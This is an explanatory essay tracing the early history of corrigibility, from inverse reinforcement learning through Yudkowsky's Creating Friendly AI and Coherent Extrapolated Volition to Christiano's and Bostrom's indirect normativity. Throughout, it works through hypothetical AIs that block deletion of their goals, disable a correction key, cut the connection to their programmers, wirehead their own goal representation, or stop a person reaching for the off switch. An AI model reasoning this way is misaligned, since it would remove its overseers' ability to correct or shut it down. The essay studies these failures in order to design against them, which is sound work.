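Many reward functions pass this test. If one passes, so does any positive multiple of it. A function that gives every state the same reward always passes, because V is then equal everywhere and both sides of the inequality are the same. So the fact that a woman always acts in a certain way is consistent with her not caring about anything.

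Less trivial alternatives cause more trouble for an assistant. A traveller who always takes a taxi to the station may be afraid of missing her train, or she may dislike buses. If a new express bus is faster than any taxi, the assistant should book the bus in the first case and a taxi in the second, but it can't work out from her past journeys which explanation is right. Ng and Russell added further criteria for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward function under which the observed policy beats the next best by a wide margin, but these criteria add no evidence about which candidate is correct.

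Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell's 1998 abstract with the observation that even perfect information about someone's optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward. They showed that, in a model where people choose with a certain amount of randomness, the reward can be recovered up to a constant by observing the same person in sufficiently different environments or with two different discount rates.

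In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) kept all the candidate reward functions and gave them probabilities, starting with a prior distribution and updating it on the expert's actions. Their method assumes that the expert is more likely to choose actions that are better for her. The probability that she chooses an action is proportional to the exponential of a constant times the action's value to her. The larger the constant, the more reliably she chooses well.

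Suppose three explanations of the traveller's choices are equally likely and the constant is 1. If she is worried about time, the taxi is better than the bus by 2, and she takes it with probability e²/(e² + 1) = 0.88. If she wants to save money, the bus is better by 1, and she takes the taxi with probability 0.27. If she is indifferent, the probability is 0.5. After she has taken the taxi once, the probabilities of the three explanations are 0.53, 0.16 and 0.30. After ten taxis in a row, the probability that she is indifferent falls to about 0.3%, because an indifferent traveller would very probably have taken at least one bus. The method therefore treats consistent behaviour as evidence against indifference, the reward function that could explain any choice. It can't distinguish a fear of being late from a dislike of buses if both predict the same choices, and the ratio of their probabilities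 then doesn't change from the prior.

Ramachandran and Amir mention two uses for such a distribution in their abstract. One is preference elicitation, in which knowing the reward is an end in itself. The other is apprenticeship learning, in which a program learns to perform a task by working out what an expert is trying to achieve. Preference elicitation leaves open what a machine should do with its knowledge, and in apprenticeship learning the machine learns to act as the expert does. Neither is quite the same as serving the person whose reward is being learned, a relation that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning later made explicit.

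### Overruling the assistant

People could easily overrule all of these programs. One of the twelve principles in Horvitz's 1999 paper was to give users an efficient way to start and stop automated services, because a system that acts under uncertainty will sometimes choose badly. If a LookOut user said "go away", the animated assistant nodded and disappeared. A patient could ignore the recommended test, and someone looking for a file could keep clicking.

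LookOut could act, ask the user or do nothing, and Boutilier's system could ask a question or make a decision. Their designers gave neither system an action that would disable the user's controls, so the models did not address whether a system would have an incentive to disable them.

One could have answered the question with Horvitz's equations. In the table above, an unwanted calendar is worth 0.1 to a user who can close it. Suppose it is worth 0 to a user who can't. When LookOut is 90% sure that she wants to schedule something, acting is worth 0.91 with a working close button and 0.90 without one. As long as she closes only the calendars she doesn't want, a LookOut that could disable the button would do better by leaving it alone. But LookOut had no access to the button, so nobody had a reason to do this calculation.

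## A goal held as a hypothesis: Creating Friendly AI (2001)

A designer does have a reason to do such a calculation if the program can reach its own controls. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, planned for an AI that could read and rewrite its own code, and so could remove any control its makers built into it. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published this near-book-length document on 15 June 2001. The main ideas are at least eight weeks older. Yudkowsky's e-mail of 18 April 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, announced a draft whose contents list already has the entries "Why structure matters" and "External reference semantics".

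Yudkowsky wanted a design that would keep working however intelligent the AI became and would not depend on the AI believing something false. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. Under those conditions, people can correct the AI's goals only if the AI expects to do better by letting them.

Yudkowsky called a goal that the AI pursues for its own sake a supergoal. A subgoal is desirable only to the extent that the AI predicts it will lead to a supergoal. In one of his examples, a data-mining program tries to be efficient because efficiency helps it fulfil users' requests, and it fulfils requests because it is 98% confident that doing so leads to "Friendliness", its one supergoal. The remaining 2% allows for exceptions it may discover, such as a request from Saddam Hussein. Any goal-directed program that learns can revise its subgoals in this way.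 Yudkowsky asked what it would take for an AI to treat its supergoals as open to revision too.

### Telling an AI to love its parents

*Creating Friendly AI* introduces the problem with four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells an AI "Love thy mommy and daddy", and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

In the first dialogue, the programmer protests that he meant something else and tries to revise the goal system. The AI points out that a revision would make the universe much less likely to end up as copies of him, and carries on. It understands that he meant something different, but its goal is to make copies, and what he meant does not affect how many there will be.

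In the second dialogue, the programmers have added a "meta-supergoal", which the AI interprets as maximising the programmer's satisfaction with its goal system. The AI now agrees to drop the copies, because they were only a means to his satisfaction. Then it offers to rewire his brain so that he is as satisfied as possible. He objects that the things he is satisfied with are what matter, and the AI replies that he will soon be completely satisfied with the rewiring too. The patch makes the AI respond to the programmer, but it also gives the AI a new fixed objective, one level above the old one.

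The third AI regards its goals as the result of what a sane version of the programmer would want, a design Yudkowsky called causal validity semantics. It takes the programmer's statements seriously because he usually approximates that ideal well, and it assumes that his later statements are better informed than his earlier ones. It therefore readily agrees to change its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest during the conversation.

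The fourth AI also suspects that it ought to make copies, but it considers that it might be wrong. If it is right, a ten-second delay would do little harm, while obliterating the Midwest by mistake would do a great deal. So it asks, learns that it had misunderstood, and strengthens the habits of thought that led it to check.

The third and fourth AIs both accept correction, but they behave differently before any correction arrives. Only the fourth calculates the value of asking, though the third may be just as uncertain. Suppose a ten-second delay loses 1 unit of utility and a mistaken transformation loses 1,000,000. If the programmer's answer would always reveal a mistake, asking is worth the delay whenever the probability of a mistake is above one in a million.

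The fourth dialogue doesn't show that uncertainty alone is enough. Yudkowsky also gave this AI "ethical injunctions", rules it should keep even when breaking them seems justified, because the apparent justification is more likely to come from a mistake in its reasoning. The AI has also rehearsed similar cases and remembers getting its goals wrong before. Any of these might have made it stop and ask. His argument for uncertainty itself comes after the dialogues.

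### Three goals out of three

The argument begins with an AI that has three supergoals, G1, G2 and G3, and is certain of all of them. Its programmers want to delete G3. If the AI prevents this, its future self will pursue all three, so it predicts that all of its current supergoals will be fulfilled. If it allows the deletion, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2, so it predicts that only those two will be fulfilled. It therefore prevents the deletion.

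Omohundro later applied the same reasoning to his chess robot, counting games instead of goals. In a footnote, Yudkowsky also noted an exception for an AI threatened with destruction, and added that such an AI would do even better to cheat if it could get away with it.

Subgoals do not cause this trouble. Suppose the AI pursues a subgoal S1 because it thinks S1 leads to G1. It would be foolish to drop S1 for no reason, but the AI approves in advance of a rule to drop S1 if it learns that S1 doesn't lead to G1, because it expects to learn this only if S1 really is useless. It also has no motive to protect S1 by raising its own confidence that S1 leads to G1 from 90% to 100%. The AI judges every action, including changes to itself, by how well it serves the supergoals, and this change would divert effort from whatever else serves G1.

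Yudkowsky proposed treating supergoals the same way. Under what he called external reference semantics, the AI's supergoals are probabilistic hypotheses about something outside it, so it does not regard its current ones as correct by definition. The score of three out of three is then no longer decisive, because G3 may be a mistake.

Suppose the AI is 90% sure that G3 belongs among its goals. Pursuing G3 is worth 1 if it belongs and −4 if it doesn't. An AI that blocks all changes expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 from G3. If the programmers delete G3 only when it is mistaken, an AI that lets them do so expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Even if they also delete a correct G3 10% of the time, the AI expects 0.81. Blocking them is better only if they would delete a correct G3 more than 44% of the time.

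The AI in this calculation has no goal of obeying its programmers or letting them edit it. Yudkowsky insisted that its willingness to accept changes should come from its uncertainty, not from a "let the programmers make alterations" goal, which he called adversarial, exploitative and prone to failure, much like the patch in the second dialogue. The AI therefore has no reason to welcome every edit. If a fault in its memory deleted goals at random, it would learn nothing from the deletions about which goals were right, and it would have good reason to repair the fault.

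According to Alex_Altair's wiki summary of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI needs this design once it can resist changes to its supergoals or form the idea that it should protect them. Programmers can correct a simpler program whether or not it represents its goals as uncertain.

### Weights that are not probabilities

It is easy to build a system that appears to hold its goals as hypotheses but doesn't. Yudkowsky listed what a system would need if someone wanted only probabilistic supergoals. Each supergoal would have a probability that affected the desirability of its subgoals, the probabilities would sometimes change, and the system could imagine futures in which they had changed. He pointed out that such a system has the same structure as one with several goals of different strengths, where certain events adjust the strengths, and that "calling this quantitative strength a 'probability'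 doesn't make it one."

Suppose an AI has two supergoals, A and B, numbered 0.7 and 0.3, and can pursue only one of them. A programmer can press a key that changes the numbers to 0 and 1. If the numbers are strengths, the AI now values a future devoted to A at 0.7 and one devoted to B at 0.3. Pressing the key would switch it from A to B, a loss of 0.4, so the AI disables the key. Now suppose the numbers are the probabilities that A or B is the right goal, and the AI believes the programmer will press the key exactly when B is right. Disabling the key and pursuing A gives the AI a 0.7 chance of pursuing the right goal, while leaving the key alone makes it certain to do so.

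The numbers and the effect of pressing the key are the same in both cases, but only the second AI has a belief about why the programmer would press it.

Yudkowsky expected a carelessly designed system to fail in another way, which resembles the second dialogue. If some signal raises and lowers the strengths of the goals, the signal can become the system's real objective, and the listed supergoals become stand-ins for it. The original problem then remains, because the signal is "correct by definition", as the original goals were.

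### A hundred thousand possible worlds

To turn the numbers into real probabilities, Yudkowsky gave the AI a theory about its programmers. In this theory, there is something called Friendliness, the programmers are objects in the outside world with accurate knowledge of it, and that knowledge affects what they type. The AI can then treat a typed remark like a reading from an instrument.

He worked through a case in which the AI is 90% sure that some action X is Friendly. It imagines 100,000 possible worlds and sorts them by whether X is Friendly and what the programmer says about it:

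| The programmer's remark | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | Probability that X is Friendly, given the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "X is Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
| "X is unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| No remark | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

Each remark rules out all the worlds outside its row. Approval leaves 72,100 possible worlds, and X is Friendly in 72,000 of them. Disapproval leaves 9,009, and X is unFriendly in 9,000 of them, or 99.90%. A single remark therefore makes the AI nearly certain, even when it contradicts the 90% prior that X is Friendly. Silence raises that probability from 90% to 95.24%, because the programmer is more likely to speak up about something unFriendly.

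Disapproval is such strong evidence because the AI expects it in only 9 of the 90,000 worlds where X is Friendly. How often the programmer condemns unFriendly things matters much less. If she wrongly condemned a Friendly action one time in 20, the 9 worlds would become 4,500, and her disapproval would make it only 67% likely that X was unFriendly. The AI's willingness to change its mind about its goal therefore depends on how reliable it thinks its programmers are. In Yudkowsky's design, the programmers themselves supply the initial estimate.

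The same six counts appear earlier in Yudkowsky's document, in an example about whether curiosity leads to discoveries. The AI starts out giving this a 10% probability, and the programmer's "yes" raises it to 99.90%. Yudkowsky admitted that he had made up the numbers, though he had chosen their proportions deliberately. The traveller on her way to the station revised her beliefs about the bus by Bayes' rule, but the value she put on catching her train stayed fixed. In Yudkowsky's design, the AI also revises its beliefs about what is worth pursuing, using the same arithmetic that it uses for ordinary facts, which is why he could reuse the counts.

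Yudkowsky thought assigning a single probability to a whole description of Friendliness was too crude. He wanted the AI to treat Friendliness as a scientist treats any complicated subject, holding many separate conclusions with different degrees of confidence and recognizing that it knew nothing about large parts of it.

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted to two mailing lists, Hibbard (2003) complained that the institute had set no rigorous standard for "changes to supergoal content" and had left the meaning of its key terms to the programmers or to the AI itself. He feared that the wealthy organisations building AI would define these terms to suit themselves. The figures in the table above support his concern. If a company's programmers typed "X is Friendly" about everything profitable, an AI using those figures would still raise the probability that each statement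 was true to 99.86%. External reference semantics helps when well-meaning programmers have written down the wrong goal, but not when the programmers want the wrong thing.

### Three ways to represent the same goal

A program that can examine its own goals has to represent them to itself somehow. Yudkowsky compared three ways of doing this. Imagine that the AI stores its supergoal as concept number G0025, labelled "Friendliness", and that the concept contains a list of descriptions such as "fulfil requests" and "don't violate volitions". The AI might think of itself as trying to achieve:

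1. whatever concept G0025 contains;
2. the descriptions on the list;
3. something in the outside world that the list approximately describes.

An AI of the first kind can cheat by replacing the list with something easier, such as "count to ten". Before making the change, it checks whether the resulting future would achieve whatever G0025 contains. In that future G0025 contains "count to ten", so the change passes the check. Yudkowsky called this wireheading, meaning that an indicator of success has replaced success itself.

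Something similar had already happened in Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which invented its own rules of thumb and scored them by their usefulness. In Lenat's account, which Yudkowsky quoted, one rule earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Lenat solved the problem by putting a small part of the code where the rest of the program could not modify it. Yudkowsky accepted that measure for the early stages of any AI, but not as a long-term solution for one that could understand and redesign its own code.

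An AI of the second kind checks the imagined future against its actual list. A future in which it only counts to ten fulfils no requests, so it leaves the list alone. But it applies the same check when the programmers want to improve the list by adding an item or removing a bad one. It judges the result by its present list and finds that keeping that list does better. Yudkowsky thought this AI, which scored three out of three, was too stable.

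The third kind of AI avoids both problems. Changing the list would not change what the list describes, so the AI gains nothing by cheating. When the programmers say that an item is wrong, the AI learns something about what the list is meant to describe. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI gives its current list a 92% probability of being right. It still has to check its plans against the list, since it has nothing else to check them against, but it treats the result as an estimate.

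Yudkowsky stressed that there was nothing exotic about holding a goal as a hypothesis. An AI can easily change the colour in its concept of the sky to green, but doing so doesn't change the sky. An AI that confused the two would make false predictions about what it would see, and those errors would correct it. He wanted the AI to use its concept of Friendliness in the same way. The comparison is slightly too favourable, because an AI can observe the sky directly, but in the simplest version of the design it learns about Friendliness only through the programmers. If their remarks stop reaching it, none of its predictions about Friendliness can fail.

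### Why it should keep listening

Uncertainty about its goal gives the AI a reason to accept corrections that reach it. Yudkowsky argued that the same uncertainty also gives it a reason not to block them from arriving.

Suppose that a possible future X has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that the description has a 90% chance of being correct. X then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being Friendly. (Strictly, 81% is a minimum, because X could be Friendly even if the description is wrong.) By the same calculation, a second future with an 80% chance of fitting the description has a 72% chance of being Friendly. The AI's doubt about the description reduces both figures by a tenth, so it still prefers the first future. Yudkowsky observed that the uncertainty cancels out like this in most choices.

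The AI's uncertainty about its goal affects its choice when one of the actions would stop it from learning more. Suppose the programmers' questions slow the AI down. If it cuts the connection to them, its plan has a 95% chance of fitting its description of Friendliness, and otherwise only 92%. An AI that is certain of the description will cut the connection. An AI that is 90% sure gets 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 by cutting it. If it stays connected, it gets 0.9 × 0.92 = 0.828 from the possibility that the description is right. It also gains from the possibility that the description is wrong, because the programmers may then correct it. If they would succeed half the time, this adds 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.92 = 0.046, for a total of 0.874, so the AI stays connected. It would cut the connection if the programmers' chance of correcting it were below about 29%.

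The whole gain comes from the 10% in which the description is wrong. If we assume that any particular description is right, the connection to the programmers only gets in the way. Yudkowsky therefore said that the desire to learn has to come from the unknown thing that the AI's present beliefs about Friendliness describe, not from any of those beliefs. He called learning a "child goal" of the supergoal content that the AI does not yet know. The AI only needs to know that more information generally leads to more knowledge, and that knowing its goal makes it more likely to achieve it. It doesn't need any idea of what is in the missing 10%.

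*Creating Friendly AI* describes two ways an AI could decide whether to ask its programmers what Friendliness is. It could reason in general terms that asking is a good way to find out, whatever the answer turns out to be. A less intelligent AI could go through specific possibilities instead. If Friendliness is X and the AI asks, the programmers will probably say so, and it has a 90% chance of choosing X. If it doesn't ask, it has a 50% chance. The same holds if Friendliness is Y, so asking is better either way.

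The 50% applies to an AI that has no idea which of the two options is right. Let p be the probability that the AI gives to the more likely option, and let r be the probability that the programmers' answer leads it to the right choice. Without asking, the AI picks the option it thinks more likely and is right with probability p. An answer that contradicts this pick should change its mind only if r is greater than p. In that case, asking raises its chance of being right from p to r. In Yudkowsky's case this is a gain of 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.9. But an AI that is already 90% sure of X gains nothing by consulting programmers who are right 90% of the time.

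In the table of possible worlds the programmers are much more reliable than that, so even an AI that starts at 90% gains by listening to them. If it does X without waiting for the programmer, it is right in 90,000 of the 100,000 worlds. If it waits, and does X unless the programmer objects, it is right in 72,000 + 17,991 + 9,000 = 98,991. The motive to listen depends on how much better the programmers' judgement is than the AI's own, so an AI can be quite uncertain and still gain nothing by listening.

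### How close this comes to the later proof

These few pages contain all four steps of the argument behind the off-switch game, fifteen years before the Berkeley paper. Friendliness is a fact outside the AI, the AI's supergoals are probable descriptions of that fact, and what the programmers say is evidence about it. The AI therefore does better by its own estimate if it leaves the programmers able to correct it.

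Yudkowsky explained these steps in prose and small examples but did not prove a general result. His comparison of 90% with 50% is an instance of the decision theorists' theorem about free information, which would have helped him, but he cited no earlier work on it in this passage. He also assigned probabilities to descriptions and to statements such as "X is Friendly", whereas the later models assign them to complete utility functions. Without a utility function for each hypothesis, the AI cannot weigh a small chance of disaster against a large chance of a modest gain. The fourth AI does weigh them when it thinks of the Midwest, but the 81% calculation counts only the chance of success.

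The largest gap is in his treatment of people. The programmers in the table behave like a measuring instrument with known error rates, with no options to choose between and nothing to gain or lose. The AI can therefore calculate what to infer from their remarks, but it has no model of why they make them or how they would react to its actions. Horvitz's group had already found in the 1990s that people who received bad advice began to behave as though the advice had been right. A fixed table of error rates can't represent such a change in behavior.

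Yudkowsky also treated a programmer's edit to the AI's goals much like a remark about them, although the theorem covers only remarks. An AI that lets a programmer delete G3 gives up the decision about whether to keep it, so it also has to consider how often she deletes goals that it should have kept.

The passage also does not deal with switching the AI off. After the programmers delete G3, the AI carries on with better goals, so it can count the improvement in its future actions as a benefit. If they switch it off, it will take no future actions, so that benefit gives it no reason to let them. Its reason would have to be that its present plan may be worse than doing nothing. An AI that compared possibilities as Yudkowsky described could take this into account, since being switched off scores higher than the plan in every case where the plan does harm. He did not apply the method to being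 switched off.

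## Goals defined by idealised reflection: from extrapolated volition to indirect normativity (2004 to 2014)

The AI that Yudkowsky described in 2001 learns its goal from its programmers, which doesn't help if they sincerely want the wrong thing. Causal validity semantics already allowed for some difference between what people type and what a sane version of them would endorse. Yudkowsky went further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He thought the programmers were ordinary people who deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and he proposed that the AI aim at what humankind as a whole would want after reflection.

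The essay also explains where his earlier work came from. At about twenty, he realised that an AI with a constant utility function would let nobody tamper with that function, and that he needed one people could correct. By his own account he knew the mathematics but not the standard names, so he made up his own. This may be why the 2001 document uses the term "supergoals" where an economist would use "utility".

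### What Fred would choose

Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called Fred's request his decision. Fred's volition is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

Most wishes are harder to work out than this one. Yudkowsky imagined a procedure, which he called a dynamic, that takes facts about Fred, perhaps a complete readout of his brain state, and calculates what he would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more the person he wishes he were. Thinking faster, for example, he might find a simple way to reach a banana that he would otherwise have missed. *Normative extrapolated volition* shows how self-knowledge can change a wish, using the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes her motive is goodness. If she could see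 a printout of her own emotions, she would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change her mind. Fred would also have "grown up farther together" with everyone else, because people form many of their views by arguing with one another.

Yudkowsky used three provisional measures of how far to trust such a calculation. Spread is unpredictability, as when the best possible prediction is a 30% chance that Fred will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. He would readily agree to a short-distance volition once it was explained, would need a long education to accept a medium-distance one, and could not comprehend a long-distance one.

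Yudkowsky thought that people should act on what someone would want on reflection only when it is close to what that person wants now. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, he thought we should accept the friend's decision, because we are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives. He held that different precautions apply to an AI.

Yudkowsky wanted to frame the question so that finding an approximate answer was "a question of simple fact", which an AI could work on by ordinary Bayesian reasoning. The objective is therefore external to the AI, which has only probabilistic beliefs about it.

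### When wishes do not agree

The AI is to act on wishes that cohere, meaning that many people's extrapolated volitions strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few others strongly disagree. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong and clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier for people's extrapolated volitions to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with it now.

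Where humanity has not made up its mind, the AI should leave the options open and wait for the decision, much as Kreps's diner books the restaurant with the longer menu. Where spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

This rule does not follow from maximising expected utility. Suppose the AI assigns a 55% chance that people's extrapolated volitions would welcome some change, making it worth 10, and a 45% chance that they would reject it, making it worth −10. The expected value is 5.5 − 4.5 = +1, so an expected-utility maximiser that cannot learn more goes ahead. Yudkowsky's AI stops because its designers programmed it to stop when the answer is too uncertain. Calling a programmer might also be worthwhile for the information it would provide, but he did not make that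 argument here.

Humanity might turn out not to want anything coherent, and Yudkowsky insisted that the AI must not force an agreement that doesn't exist. The programmers could then try another plausible definition of "want". He suggested limiting them to about three attempts, because anyone who tries sixteen definitions will probably end up choosing the result they like.

He changed his mind about part of this within two days, and left both versions in the essay. He had been treating extrapolated volition as a way to run the world, when its purpose was to find out what kind of AI, if any, humanity would want. If changing the initial program required broad compromise, people could be stuck with its mistakes, so he no longer wanted it to include the coherence rules if they would make it hard to replace. For the same reason he started from a collective procedure, which could decide to grant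 each individual their own wish. A procedure that started from separate individual wishes could never change the rules by which those individuals affect each other.

### A judge with one bit

The extrapolation might go badly even if it worked as designed. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to care about fairness. The rest might approve a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. One of his questioners found this very uncomfortable and wanted inalienable rights. Yudkowsky refused to write any into the initial program. He said that if he listed ten, at least three would be wrong, and that a programmer who decides the outcome in advance has taken over the world.

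Yudkowsky suggested a different safeguard, which he called the Last Judge. Before the programmers commit themselves, someone they have chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness looks at the outcome the AI predicts and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky wrote that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", so the judge can reject the outcome but can't ask for changes.

The judge's task is hard because any good future will contain something that horrifies people today. A visitor from 1800 might be glad to learn that slavery had ended, then recoil from interracial marriage. The judge has to distinguish that kind of shock from a moral catastrophe. Yudkowsky was not sure a judge would be necessary. He thought a finished theory of Friendly AI would establish which checks were sufficient.

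In Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers have an off switch only before launch. He thought they must at some point make their last decision and set the AI "irrevocably in motion", after which they have no special role. From then on, the AI replaces itself or shuts down only if people's extrapolated volitions are against having such a system.

A person's present decision carries some weight in her extrapolated volition, but the extrapolation may overrule that decision if it would predictably horrify her future self. Yudkowsky expected people's decisions and volitions to converge as they became wiser, until they could decide matters by voting directly. Until then, if a crowd demanded that the AI stop, it would do so only if it calculated that wiser versions of the crowd would agree.

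### A person, a computer and a number

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* left the technical side for later. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) connected the general idea with moral philosophy. They argued that human values are too complex to write down directly, and recommended "ideal preference" theories, in which value depends on what people would want under ideal conditions. Neither work gave a definition that could be programmed directly.

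Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, supplied one. He announced it on the forum LessWrong in *Formalizing value extrapolation*, where he and other members discussed the details. His reason for writing was practical: while people face the threat of catastrophe, they should concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to somebody with more time. The person with more time would exist only inside a mathematical definition, which has four parts:

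1. **H, a person.** We record data about one person's brain, for example from neuroimaging, and include the data in the definition. H is the model of the brain that an exhaustive search would select as the explanation of the data. The definition picks out H even if nobody ever carries out the search.
2. **T, a computer.** T is an ideal computer with no limits on time or memory. To define it we only have to specify how it responds to each input, for instance as a version of the programming language Python with unlimited memory.
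3. **The deliberation.** H sits at the terminal of T, for as long as H likes. H can create a pleasant place to work, bring in simulated colleagues, run simulations of worlds like ours, and work out what ought to happen.
4. **U, the output.** At the end the process returns a single number. The AI's goal is to make that number as large as possible.

An AI can influence the result of a calculation that its makers have fixed in advance, because the deliberators can simulate the AI along with its world. Suppose they decide to return 0.9 if the simulated AI cures diseases and 0.1 if it harms people. The simulated AI makes the same choice as the real one, so if the real AI decides to cure diseases, the result is 0.9.

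The AI can form beliefs about U without running the process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares U with the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define and very hard to calculate exactly, though a mathematician can still say a good deal about it. Christiano argued that if the AI can reason as well as we can, it will avoid whatever we suspect would score badly, such as torturing people.

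One participant in *Formalizing value extrapolation* disputed this argument. Suppose the designers replace the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and tell the AI to search for the data that match it. The definition still picks out the same person and the same U, but an AI that can't break the code learns nothing from it about whether torture is bad. The original brain data might be nearly as opaque to an AI with limited computing power. A precise definition therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI can form useful beliefs about what it defines. The proposal has a partial answer, that the AI could recognise that people are good at predicting other people and ask them. The critic doubted that the AI would know what to ask.

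Christiano later restated the idea more simply in *Indirect decision theory*, on Arbital. He defined the utility of a possible world as how good he would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. He wrote that an AI uncertain about that judgement "will behave sensibly in light of its uncertainty".

### Trouble in the deliberation

Participants in the LessWrong discussion found many ways the deliberation could go wrong. With unlimited computing power, H could create an attractive companion, then further pleasures, and put off the problem forever. H's first choices about the simulated surroundings could shape all the later ones. If people's real values are partly selfish, the simulated people might instruct the AI to look after them instead of us. If the AI could influence the deliberators, it might lead them to choose a number that was easy to raise. One participant suggested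 that the process take no input from the AI, much as other researchers have proposed confining an AI so that it can't influence its operators.

A different problem arises before the AI has worked out much about U. At that stage it hardly knows what its goal requires, but it can already see that computing power would help it find out, so it might take over everything within reach to do the calculation. Another participant was less worried, and argued that an AI able to see that taking over the world would serve U could probably also see that it should do so without destroying anything.

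*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that modelling a person's brain involves hidden moral choices. Perhaps the model should leave out hunger, because it makes people less charitable, or perhaps it should keep hunger in, because our capacity to go hungry is part of why we sympathise with others. Each choice could change what the person concludes after centuries of reflection. The objection seems right, and it also applies to extrapolated volition, because Yudkowsky's programmers have to choose a starting point. He admitted that their choices would make a huge difference.

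Christiano wrote in his summary of the post that his proposal was not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, and he told LessWrong that "you wouldn't want to run an AI with the values I lay out". As far as he knew, though, it was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI pursuing it without any restrictions would not obviously bring about something terrible. The proposal was an advance because it was precise enough for people to make specific objections to it.

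### Bostrom's three options

The term "indirect normativity" in Christiano's title came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Pablo's *Indirect normativity* describes it as an approach that specifies an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Bostrom argued for it in chapter 13 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a superintelligence that gained decisive power would shape the future according to its values, and that we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. If we built our present moral opinions into it, we would make our mistakes permanent.

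Bostrom supported this with the principle of epistemic deference, which holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so we should defer to its opinion wherever we can, including on questions of value. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the machine leaves a decision to a person because she knows something it doesn't.

He considered three main versions of an indirect goal. The first was Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition.

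The second was moral rightness, in which the AI has the goal of doing what is morally right and uses its superior intelligence to find out what that is. The designers then don't have to decide whose volition to extrapolate, or how far. But this works only if there are moral facts to find. A participant in *Superintelligence 24*, a discussion from an online reading group on the book, explained that morality is objective if moral claims are true or false regardless of what the person making them thinks. Even if there are such facts, people might not like the result. If it is right to produce as much pleasure as possible, the AI might turn everything it can reach, including us, into whatever material produces pleasure most efficiently.

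Bostrom's third option, moral permissibility, is less demanding. Among the actions that are morally permissible, the AI chooses one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. Bostrom pointed out that if people kept the Milky Way for themselves, about a hundred billion other galaxies would be available for producing pleasure. Under this option, the AI could leave us our galaxy if morality allows it to do less than the best.

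As a fallback, his wording for this goal had the AI shut down in a controlled way if, for example, there were no moral facts or the instruction had no clear meaning. But the AI decides whether one of these conditions holds, and the clause doesn't help an operator who wants to turn the machine off for some other reason.

In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (December 2014), Bostrom described extrapolated volition as a candidate for the best solution, but one that might be very difficult to implement, and looked for inferior goals that would be easier. One was the "Hail Mary" approach, which tries to give an AI the values that superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want it to have.

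### Learning about people without listening to them

All these goals are external and uncertain, so they satisfy the first two steps of the argument for leaving the off switch alone. The third step is less straightforward, because what people say and do is only some of the evidence about how they would judge things after reflection. An AI can also get evidence from brain scans, history or mathematics.

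Suppose an AI gives a 0.7 probability that idealised reflection would score its plan at 0.9, and a 0.3 probability that the score would be 0.1. Being switched off would score 0.6. Going ahead at once has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. If a woman can switch the AI off, and makes the right choice nine times in ten, leaving the decision to her is worth

0.7 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6) + 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.774.

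If she is its only source of information, the AI defers to her. But suppose it can find out for certain what the score would be through its own research. It then carries out the plan if the score is 0.9 and switches itself off otherwise, which is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. The AI does better by doing the research unless that reduces this value by more than 0.036. If the score is 0.9 and she then reaches for the switch, stopping would lose 0.3, so the AI has a reason to prevent her.

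The AI in this example serves what she would want after reflection, so it isn't disloyal, and it may even be right about what she would want. But its research could be mistaken, because its model of her is poor or reflection was badly defined. Her ability to switch it off would then be the last chance to catch the error, yet the same calculation would give the AI the same reason to stop her.

In later work Christiano gave real people a larger part in the definition. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagined having two days to answer a question Q, with access to a function J that answers questions. His answer is R[Q, J]. If J already gives the answers he would give with its help, so that J = R[J], then further reflection changes nothing and J represents his considered judgement. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that certain continuous functions must map some point to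 itself, guarantees that at least one such J exists if its answers can be random. Anyone with a candidate J can test it by giving Christiano a question and a few days to answer it. This lets a living person check the machine's answers, but it still gives the machine no reason to stop when he asks it to.

### Understanding a wish and adopting it

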